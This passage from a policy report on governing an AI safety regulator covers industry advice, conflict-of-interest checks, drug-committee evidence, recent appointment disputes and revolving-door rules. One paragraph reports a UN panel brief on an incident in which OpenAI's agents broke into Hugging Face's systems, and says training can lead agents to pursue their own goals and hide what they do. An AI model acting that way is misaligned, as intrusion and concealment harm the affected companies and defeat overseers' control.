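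Nguyen and colleagues would also have developers sign multi-year agreements covering both their payments and the testers' access to their models, including models used only internally. A developer couldn't then quietly end one while continuing the other. This helps a voluntary body more than a regulator with the legal power to demand access.

### Using companies' knowledge without giving them votes

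Developers can share most of what they know with a regulator without holding a seat on its board. FINRA has 13 advisory committees that comment on proposed rules and five regional committees that report on industry trends. The EU's AI Act sets up an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society groups and academics. Advisers don't vote on the board's decisions, but a company that gives advice in private could still have too much influence. The regulator should publish the advice it receives, apart from security-sensitive details, and explain in writing why it followed or rejected it.

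Technical committees can do more of the work, since they draft the rules that the board later approves. Thomas bases his model on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a self-regulatory organization for the power grid, whose committee of industry experts can warn the board directly about new risks. The corporation's industry members also vote on each reliability standard before the independent trustees adopt it. An AI regulator that wanted companies' advice without giving them votes should copy the committee and leave out the industry vote.

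For AI, Thomas would have each developer name safety officers, who would form a committee across the companies. He suggests licensing the officers who sign off on safety tests. An officer would keep her licence when she changed jobs but could lose it for signing a false report, so she would have more reason to resist a manager who asked her to sign one. Whether this worked would depend on how many other employers valued the licence, and officers would have few other frontier developers to move to.

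Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to the regulator for a limited time, bring in the most current knowledge, but also people who expect to return to the company. Thomas would limit seconded employees to the committees that draft rules and leave testing to permanent staff, who answer to the board. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a safer use, having seconded engineers build the shared testing tools. In either case, seconded engineers should not help design a test that their own employer is about to take.

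Industry expertise is hardest to use in disciplinary cases. FINRA (2016) proposed a 15-member council for its disciplinary appeals in which non-industry members would outnumber industry ones. Thousands of brokerage firms belong to FINRA, so it can usually find industry members with no stake in a particular case. Only a handful of firms develop frontier AI, so almost any panel member who worked for one would be judging a rival or an ally. An AI appeals panel should therefore exclude people who currently work in the industry. It could call developers' engineers as witnesses, and both sides could question them.

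## Check candidates for conflicts of interest

Any limit on industry seats requires deciding who counts as industry. A researcher who left a frontier developer years ago may still own its shares, and one who never worked for a developer may run her university laboratory on computing power that a developer gave her. An official has a conflict of interest when her public duty competes with something she personally stands to gain or lose. The conflict exists before she makes any decision, so pointing it out does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

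Appointing authorities have four main remedies for a conflict of interest. They can require the official to publish the interest (disclosure), stay out of decisions that affect it (recusal), or sell the asset or give up the outside post (divestment). They can also appoint someone else (exclusion). The stricter remedies remove more of the conflict, but they also shrink an already small pool of candidates.

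### What to ask each candidate

The remedies in this table are for a commissioner with a vote. A milder one will often do for an adviser.

| Interest | Suitable remedy | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a developer or its main suppliers | Divestment before she starts | Moderate, because some shares are hard to sell |
| Unvested equity, which an employee loses by leaving early | Exclusion unless she gives it up | High among current employees |
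| Stake in a venture fund that backs AI companies | Divestment, or exclusion if she can't sell | High among investors, low among researchers |
| Paid consulting or a seat on a company's advisory board | Ending it, then recusal from that company's cases | Low |
| Research grants and computing credits | Disclosure, recusal from the donor's cases and no new gifts in office | Low, but exclusion would rule out many academics |
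| Grants from a philanthropist who invests in developers | Disclosure, with recusal if the grant is current and the investor's company is directly affected | Low, but exclusion would rule out much of the AI safety field |
| A spouse's job or shares | Divestment of the shares, recusal from the employer's cases | Moderate, since couples often work in the same field |
| Public commitments on AI risk | Disclosure and questioning before appointment | Low, but exclusion would rule out most people who have studied the subject |

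An official who owns shares in a company she regulates can profit from favoring it without anyone promising her anything. Suppose a commissioner owns $8 million of shares in a developer, and delaying its next model would cut the company's value by 1%. Voting for the delay would cost her $80,000, or about five months' pay on a salary of $200,000.

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code already bars executive branch officials from working on a particular matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation they serve as a director or employee. Regulations exempt diversified funds and small shareholdings. Full-time officials who have to sell assets can postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Temporary officials, known as special government employees, don't get that relief, which makes selling more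 expensive for part-time advisers.

Shares in a private company are harder to sell, because the company may have to approve the buyer. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages someone's assets without telling her what they are, doesn't help much, because she would know that the trust still held any shares the trustee couldn't sell.

Recusal works for licences and fines, which concern one company, but commissioners who write rules for the whole industry need to have sold their shares already. Suppose a state draws five commissioners at random from the pool of 40 qualified people used earlier to test a lottery, and the 24 with industry ties are split evenly among three developers. The chance that at least three commissioners must step aside is about 5% in a case about one developer, but 69% for a testing rule that binds all three. With three members recused, a commission with a fixed quorum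 of three could not vote. A US commission could have this problem, because federal ethics rules treat a regulation aimed at a small, identifiable industry as a "particular matter", which can require recusal.

Philanthropy is the most difficult financial tie in the table. Many AI safety researchers who avoid company money live on grants from people who invested early in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and provides most of the money for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested early in Anthropic and funds safety research. If Anthropic does well, these funders may have more to give away, although the researchers they support earn nothing directly. Excluding all such researchers would make a regulator more dependent on people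 from the companies.

### Which ties predicted votes on drug committees

The best evidence on which ties matter comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency usually follows their advice but doesn't have to. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared the votes of 1,379 members with the financial interests they had reported. The data covered 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

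She measured the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a member with ties voted for the company whose drug was under review (the sponsor) divided by the odds for a member without ties. The last column converts each ratio into the probability that a member with ties votes for the sponsor, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
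|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Members with ties to several companies voted much like members with none. Their competing loyalties may cancel out, or the experts whom every company wants to hire may have more of a reputation to protect. The result for advisory boards is striking, but it doesn't prove that serving on a board changed anyone's mind, because a company may invite experts who already like its drug.

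*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one participant disclosed a conflict. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the votes less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but it would not have reversed the majority at any of them. One biased vote counts for much more on a commission of five, though, because drug committees often have a dozen or more voters.

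For AI, Pham-Kanter's result suggests that a candidate who has advised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may be safer than one who has advised only OpenAI, at least when the commission is deciding on a single model. The result doesn't extend to rules that bind every developer, because a commissioner with ties to all of them would have no competing loyalty to offset her bias toward them.

### How disclosure can backfire

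Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the one that appointing authorities use most readily. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested it with jars of coins. Some participants estimated how much money was in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could inspect the jar closely and send the estimators a suggestion. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimate was. They paid others more when the estimate was high, and told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

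Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice somewhat, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 without disclosure. They also made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and because they feel the warning has made exaggeration fair.

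Participants in a short experiment have no reputation to protect. In a later study, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict, and found that those who had to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. The estimators also couldn't choose a different adviser, whereas a senator who reads a nominee's declaration can vote against the nominee. Disclosure is therefore most useful before an appointment, while someone can still reject the nominee. Publishing the same facts a year later gives the public a warning it can't act on, and may leave the official feeling that she has done enough about the conflict.

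### The ethics waivers for David Sacks

The official responsible for an appointment may waive Section 208's ban after judging that the person's interest is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of their work. In 2025 the White House granted two such waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and served as a special government employee. The first, in March, covered digital assets, and the second covered AI. According to the first waiver, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of related holdings, of which at least $85 million was his.

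*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (New York Times, 2025) examined the investments that David Sacks still held. It counted 708 in technology, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Sacks rejected the article, and his spokeswoman called the account of a conflict false, saying that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The waivers and the size of the portfolio are matters of record. His critics infer that he shaped policy to raise the value of his investments, but this is hard to test because he favoured light regulation of technology before he took the job.

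The waiver process has two weaknesses that would carry over to an AI safety regulator. Federal rules let officials weigh a holding against a person's total assets, so a rich appointee can keep a much bigger stake than a professor can. A holding worth 1% of total assets is $5,000 for someone with $500,000 and $5 million for someone with $500 million. The president's own staff can also approve a waiver for the president's nominee. Congress could set a fixed dollar limit on the holdings a waiver may cover and require the White House to publish any waiver before the Senate votes on the nominee.

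Advisers on a council can have the same interests without breaking any rules. The first 13 members of Trump's science and technology council included the heads of Meta, Nvidia, AMD and Dell but only one academic, according to R&D World. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that nearly all of them had a direct financial stake in the policies they would advise on.

### The European Commission's AI envoy

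On 3 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. He kept his post as chair of the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company. The envoy job is unpaid, runs until the end of March 2027 and gives him no power over companies. But he advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, whose officials enforce the AI Act.

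No one disputes the overlap with Siemens. The company was one of the main supporters of exempting products covered by EU machinery rules from some of the Act's requirements, and legislators adopted the change that summer, according to Világgazdaság's *Von der Leyen nevezte ki, most fél Brüsszel ellene fordult* (2026). In Haeck's *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026), Kim van Sparrentak, who led work on the Act for the Greens in the European Parliament, complained that a company that had fought AI rules now got to decide how Europe would adopt the technology. Her complaint overstates the envoy's role, which is only to make recommendations.

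The Commission replied within a day of the appointment. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported that Snabe would suspend his work on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, and that further safeguards would apply after he left. A spokesperson promised solid safeguards but withheld the details, citing data protection (Eunews, 2026). The Commission did not regard the Siemens post as a conflict. Its digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Bertuzzi, in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026), that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the envoy would work on the other side of the policy, innovation.

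The drug committee study gives some reason to worry about this arrangement. Sitting on a single company's advisory board was the tie most strongly linked to favourable votes. Snabe only suspended his advisory roles, so he could return to them in 2027, and he kept the Siemens chair, the role with the greatest responsibility for one company's success.

Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its full assessment of the conflict. On 10 June four campaign groups demanded that von der Leyen revoke his appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cites the Commission's own rules, which require each commissioner to make sure that a special adviser's outside activities don't conflict with the advisory work. The groups objected to his ties to Siemens and to his seats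 on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with technology holdings. In *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), one campaigner alleged that Snabe owned millions of euros of stock in AI companies. Snabe has said that he owns shares in one American AI company, and he denies having a conflict.

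The complaint then went to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that her first inquiry, in September, concerned only the Commission's failure to answer the groups' letter. She gave the Commission until 29 September to respond. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), published on 12 November as case 73718, lists two issues in her second inquiry, the handling of conflicts of interest and a failure to be open about decisions. Anjinho is examining whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed a possible conflict, and expects to need its internal documents, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. The Commission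 had refused to give several of those documents to members of the European Parliament and to Politico. In its defence, it argued that Snabe's report would be public and that anyone could check it.

Snabe delivered the report well before the planned date of March 2027, while the inquiry was still open. He recommends simplifying rules, certifying AI systems faster and raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Siemens has commercial interests in some of the fields the report covers, as cash.ch's *KI-Sonderbeauftragte der EU-Kommission will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen* notes, and more data centres would give Bloom Energy more potential customers. Someone with no shares might have recommended the same, and many European politicians already wanted more computing capacity.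 Readers of a public report can judge its arguments but can't see which options its author left out.

The Ombudsman can criticise an appointment and recommend changes, but she can't cancel it. According to Bertuzzi, her predecessor's office found in 2015 that the Commission had failed to address conflict concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. That finding didn't prevent a similar dispute eleven years later. An outside check would be more useful before the appointment takes effect, with the assessment published alongside the candidate's name.

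### Scientific panels in the EU and the UN

The Commission applies much stricter rules to the experts on the EU's AI Scientific Panel than to its envoy. The AI Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must also have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

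The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, thought that was too weak. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding universities and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety, who believed that officials can't manage a conflict of interest and have to eliminate it. They also warned that if the panel was not impartial, developers could get its decisions overturned. A drug company had done this with a decision on its medicine in March 2024, after complaining to the EU's Court of Justice about the experts who had assessed it.

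The legal warning is the ICCL's best argument, because it gives even a government that doesn't care about capture a reason to check its experts. The ICCL's claim that the Commission would easily find enough unconflicted academics is weaker, because the same letter cites Jonathan Kanter, then the top US antitrust official, who said that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare. The Commission filled the panel despite banning AI providers' current employees and contractors, so a ban like that is workable for part-time advisers. Banning everyone whose laboratory had ever accepted a company's gift would have made the panel much harder to fill.

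The letter also sensibly suggests putting conflicted experts on the Act's advisory forum instead of the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) was more permissive about the equivalent UN body. It proposed letting up to three experts with industry ties join each working group and giving companies a separate advisory council. A small quota lets people with useful knowledge help write the findings, but three such members would have much more influence in a group of five than in a group of 20.

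The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members and no power over companies. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the founding resolution did not specify how the panel would set its own rules. By contrast, the UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides their conflict-of-interest policy.

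The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel's report does not state the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include declarations of the members' interests. They added that this is not evidence of capture. They also disclosed that Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

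The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee review confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. They would also pool the donors' money, so that no government's contribution pays for a particular report.

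In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made the more serious allegation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". An acknowledged conflict does not show that the panel's findings were biased. Four days before the allegation appeared, the panel had published a brief on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to pursue their own goals and hide what they do.

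A panel that wanted to please OpenAI's backers would be unlikely to have written that. But some critics suspect that the panel stresses extreme risks because its donors or members already worry about them, and the brief doesn't address this. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the July report gives much more space to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who design the systems.

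### South Australia's AI commissioners

In August 2026 South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced a royal commission on AI, a public inquiry that can make recommendations but can't regulate. According to Information Age, its three commissioners are the chair, Iain Ross, an economist and former judge; Kate Pounder, who ran the Tech Council of Australia, an industry association, until early 2025; and Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who is a general partner at AIX Ventures and also works for a start-up, Moonlake AI.

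Manning's venture capital role is the kind of interest an appointing authority should examine, though nobody quoted in the article alleges a conflict and Malinauskas presented the group's expertise as its strength. General partners usually take a share of a fund's profits, so they gain when the companies it invests in grow, and faster adoption of AI could help many of those companies at once. For a temporary inquiry, it is probably enough for Manning to publish the portfolio and step back from advice affecting any company in it. A permanent regulator should require him to leave the fund.

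The government itself recently signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore training, research and investment in the state. Even a commissioner with no ties to OpenAI would report to ministers who want that partnership to succeed, and screening candidates can't remove that pressure. The state did promise that the inquiry would not delay any of its AI regulations, which makes it harder to use the inquiry as an excuse for inaction.

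### Whether a belief is a conflict

In March 2024 some staff at NIST reportedly threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The anonymous sources in VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of 'effective altruist' AI researcher* (2024) feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him in April.

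In a 2023 blog post, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. The staff's concern was reasonable, because NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement and nobody can measure a probability like that. A shared belief can also be hard to abandon when a person's friends, funders and future jobs are tied to it. But the sources gave no example of Christiano distorting a test result, and he had worked on developing ways to test models for danger.

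An ordinary conflict check would have found the more concrete concern that Christiano was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Trustees own no stake in Anthropic, but the role gave him a responsibility towards a company whose models the institute would test. He gave up the seat when he joined the government, which was the right remedy.

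US courts have been reluctant to treat opinions as conflicts. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), an appeals court held that only clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind" could bar a commissioner from writing a rule. The standard is stricter when commissioners act as judges. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the same court faulted an FTC chairman for giving a speech that seemed to prejudge a pending case. When Facebook objected in 2021 to Lina Khan's earlier writing and comments about the company, a judge ruled that she could still vote to sue it, because that vote resembled a prosecutor's decision more than a judge's.

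*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) defends a similar distinction in medical research. An expert can sell her shares but can't give up her convictions or training, so a rule that treated these as conflicts would disqualify everyone. A financial interest also gives her a reason to prefer one answer whatever the evidence shows, whereas someone who sincerely thinks a model is dangerous wants, at least in principle, to know if she is wrong.

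People defend predictions they have made in public, including those who have dismissed the danger. If a president excluded candidates who put the risk at 22% and accepted those who put it near zero, he would be choosing a side while claiming to keep ideology out. Both kinds of candidate should face the same questions. Before the Senate votes, each could state in writing which test results would persuade her to approve a model she now thinks dangerous, and which would persuade her to block one she now thinks safe. A candidate who can't name any such result is close to having the closed mind that the courts described. The public could also compare her answers with her votes.

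The commission needs a balance of beliefs about AI, because no remedy aimed at one commissioner can deal with the influence of belief. A legal cap like the one on members from the same party would not work, because nobody registers as an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Senators could still refuse to confirm a fourth commissioner who shared the outlook of the first three. The commission could also set the pass marks for a safety test before anyone saw the results, so that commissioners' expectations had less influence on the verdict.

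## Set rules on jobs before and after office

A commissioner can sell her shares before she takes office, but she still has former colleagues in the industry and may want a job there later. Revolving-door rules set how long she must wait between leaving a regulated firm and taking office, and between leaving office and joining such a firm. These rules are harder to get right in AI than in most industries because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a strict limit could rule out nearly every employer that would want her skills.

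### Three accounts of how the revolving door affects officials

The usual worry is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. A later job is the most obvious legal way for a developer to reward an official who keeps a bad test result quiet. If officials do go easy on these firms, the harm happens before they leave office, and mostly in cases involving firms that are hiring.

Another account predicts the opposite, because firms want to hire competent people and an official can prove her competence by winning difficult cases. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, trace this idea to models that two economists published in 1995. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, add a less flattering version, in which officials favour complicated rules because firms will later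 pay for someone who understands them.

Hübert, Rezaee and Colner argue, using technology insiders as their example, that an industry insider's expertise strengthens the government that hires her. A government with its own expert has less need to rely on what lobbyists tell it. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, studied the careers of everyone who served on 17 US regulatory commissions between 1887 and 2000. She concluded that commissions recruit from industry partly to learn how to regulate it and partly to win its support.

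All of these accounts could be true of the same person. A commissioner who came from a developer might understand the tests better than her colleagues, be strict with most companies and go easy on the one that had hinted at a job. On average she would look strict, so studies that compare officials with each other can miss favours that show up only when researchers compare how one official treats different firms.

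### Evidence on commissioners and agency heads

Moves between industry and regulators are common. The Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) reports that Jared Heern of Brown University traced the 818 people who served on state utility commissions between 2000 and 2020. A quarter had worked for utilities or fossil fuel companies. Of the 473 whose later careers he could follow, half went to an industry they had regulated or to related work such as consulting. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites a similar finding that 38% of state insurance commissioners joined the insurance industry.

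These figures don't show whether the moves changed any decisions, but two older studies of FCC commissioners offer some evidence. William Gormley (1979) found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely than their colleagues to vote in the industry's favour. The FCC had only seven seats at the time, so the habits of two or three people could have produced the pattern. According to Lucca and colleagues, Jeffrey Cohen (1986) found that commissioners who took industry jobs after leaving had shifted their votes towards the industry in their final year. The timing suggests that the prospect of a job may have influenced them, because someone who had always agreed with broadcasters would have voted that way from the start.

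Past jobs may also affect what commissioners talk about. Pawel Popiel (2020) analysed 7,530 speeches and statements by FCC commissioners from 1994 to 2017. According to NewsLab's summary, commissioners with industry ties gave some topics more attention and others less. This could shape the agency's agenda even if it changed no votes.

The largest recent study of leaders, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), points the other way. It followed the careers of people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% went there afterwards. Under heads who had moved between the sectors, agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year and collected 486% more money. Their rules were also longer and more complicated, which fits the idea that officials favour rules they can later explain to clients.

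This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The comparison adjusts for differences between agencies and between years, but presidents don't appoint agency heads at random. A president who wanted an active agency might choose an experienced lawyer from private practice. "Private sector" also includes companies the agency didn't regulate. The working paper gives its sample as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another. A later version by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang reaches the same conclusions.

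### Evidence on staff

Researchers know more about staff than about leaders, because staff handle many cases that can be compared. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

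SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while they worked at the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose new firms ranked in the middle for this specialisation, those whose firms ranked in the top quarter had handled cases with 28% more in damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. The pattern was weaker on some measures for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many SEC alumni. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms got much the same results as other SEC lawyers.

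The study begins only once the SEC has filed a case, so it can't detect a lawyer who persuaded her bosses not to sue. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection to The New York Times and said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. The same problem would arise at an AI regulator, where the most valuable favour to a developer might be to skip a test. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on whether departing staff weaken the SEC inconclusive.

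Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector in states and years with severe enforcement, which is hard to explain if they were going easy on banks to get jobs. Banks in trouble may have needed people who understood the rules. The researchers accept that their data can't rule out favours to individual banks.

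Patent examiners provide the best evidence of such favours. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched about a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within specialist groups, so examiners can't pick the easy ones. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The gap remained when the paper compared each examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications.

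They also found that examiners were more generous to other firms near their future employer, which might have hired them instead. The effect shrank in years when firms were hiring few examiners. Later inventors cited the resulting patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had approved weaker applications. This can happen without an explicit deal if examiners avoid annoying firms they might want to work for.

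Approvals of genetically modified crops are a closer parallel to licensing an AI model. Katic linked the careers of key US Department of Agriculture officials to how long companies waited for approval between 1995 and 2010. Companies got faster approvals while an official they would later hire still worked at the department, but lost this advantage once she left. Companies with a poor record of approvals were more likely to hire these officials.

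The crop and patent results deserve more weight for AI than the SEC results do. An SEC lawyer can show her skill against one company and then join a law firm that defends others, but an AI official would often be making decisions about her likely employer, and she could have only five or six to choose from. However, patent examiners usually work with little supervision, whereas five commissioners vote together and can publish dissents. Hopes of a future job would therefore probably influence a commission's decisions less than they would influence the work of its testing staff.

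### A former Amazon manager at the UK competition authority

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a test case for appointing a leader who once worked at a regulated firm. On 1 January 2025 it gained the power to impose special rules on technology companies with "strategic market status", which means entrenched power in a digital market. Three weeks later Doug Gurr, the former head of Amazon's UK business, replaced Marcus Bokkerink as interim chair for up to 18 months. Gurr had left Amazon in 2020 to become director of the Natural History Museum.

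The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained that he wanted regulators to make pro-business decisions. This reasoning has some merit, because a competition authority that misunderstands online business can do damage. But ministers had chosen a former Amazon manager for his sympathy with their growth plans, and Amazon was an obvious candidate for the new rules.

The CMA has not clearly become more lenient since then. In March 2025 it decided that it had no grounds to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but under Gurr's predecessor it had reached a similar decision about Amazon's investment in Anthropic. In July an inquiry found that competition in cloud computing was working badly and recommended that the CMA consider giving strategic market status to Amazon and Microsoft. In October the CMA gave that status to Google's search business and to Apple's and Google's mobile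 platforms.

Gurr can take little credit or blame for the cloud recommendation, because it came from a group of independent panel members whom the CMA's board can't instruct on a case. Britain's experience so far is therefore better evidence for using such panels than for appointing him. In January 2026 the government consulted on replacing the panels with committees of the board, which would bring these decisions closer to the chair.

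A two-year ban on hiring recent industry employees would not have excluded Gurr, who had been away from Amazon for more than four years. Recusal from Amazon's cases would not have removed every conflict of interest either, because a ruling against Microsoft's cloud business could help Amazon, its main rival. Similarly, an AI commissioner from OpenAI could step back from OpenAI's cases and still vote to delay a model from Anthropic.

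Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of a former employer's cases for one year, or two if the employer gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 as they left. An AI law could reasonably require commissioners to have been out of the industry for two years before appointment, and keep them out of a former employer's cases for two years after it. The law shouldn't extend that recusal to the employer's rivals, or a commissioner from industry would have almost nothing left to decide. Any exception to the waiting period before appointment should need a vote in Congress. Recent military officers must similarly wait several years before running the Pentagon, and Congress had to pass a law to waive that rule for James Mattis in 2017 and another for Lloyd Austin in 2021.

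Testing staff should have to recuse themselves from tests involving a former employer, but they should not have to wait between leaving industry and joining the regulator. Their current knowledge is the main reason to hire them, and a commission can assign a test to someone else when a staff member has a conflict.

### Federal limits on later jobs

Federal law mostly restricts what former officials may say to the government and leaves them free to choose their employer. Only some bank regulators face real limits on whom they may work for.

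| Rule | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime ban on specific matters | Contacting the government for a client about a case the official worked on personally | Advice behind the scenes, and lobbying on most industry-wide rules |
| Two-year ban | The same, for cases that were under her authority in her last year | The same |
| One-year cooling-off period for senior officials | Contacting her former agency for a client on any subject | Joining a regulated firm at once, and lobbying Congress |
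| Senior bank examiners, one year | Taking pay from a bank she recently examined | Joining any other bank |
| Federal Reserve governors, two years | Working for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System | Joining such a bank at once after serving a full term |

A ban on lobbying can still let a regulator take a job with a company she regulated. As an FCC commissioner, Meredith Attwell Baker voted in January 2011 to approve Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal, and four months later she announced that she was leaving to lobby for the merged company. Downie (2011), in *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless*, notes that she could not lobby the FCC for two years, but she could take the job and deal with Congress straight away. Nobody has shown that the job influenced her vote, and Comcast didn't need her vote because the merger passed four to one.

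When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, the one-year rule barred him from appearing before the SEC for the firm's clients. He could still give colleagues "behind-the-scenes" advice, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. The SEC also makes former staff file a notice if they represent clients before it within two years. These notices help outsiders spot a pattern but don't prevent former staff from representing clients.

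Presidents have tried to go further by making appointees sign ethics pledges. Donald Trump announced a five-year ban on lobbying in January 2017. Chicago Booth reports that critics found loopholes in it and that his administration hired former industry lobbyists for prominent jobs. He cancelled the pledge as he left office in 2021, and cancelled Joe Biden's two-year version when he returned in 2025. A limit for AI commissioners should therefore be in the statute.

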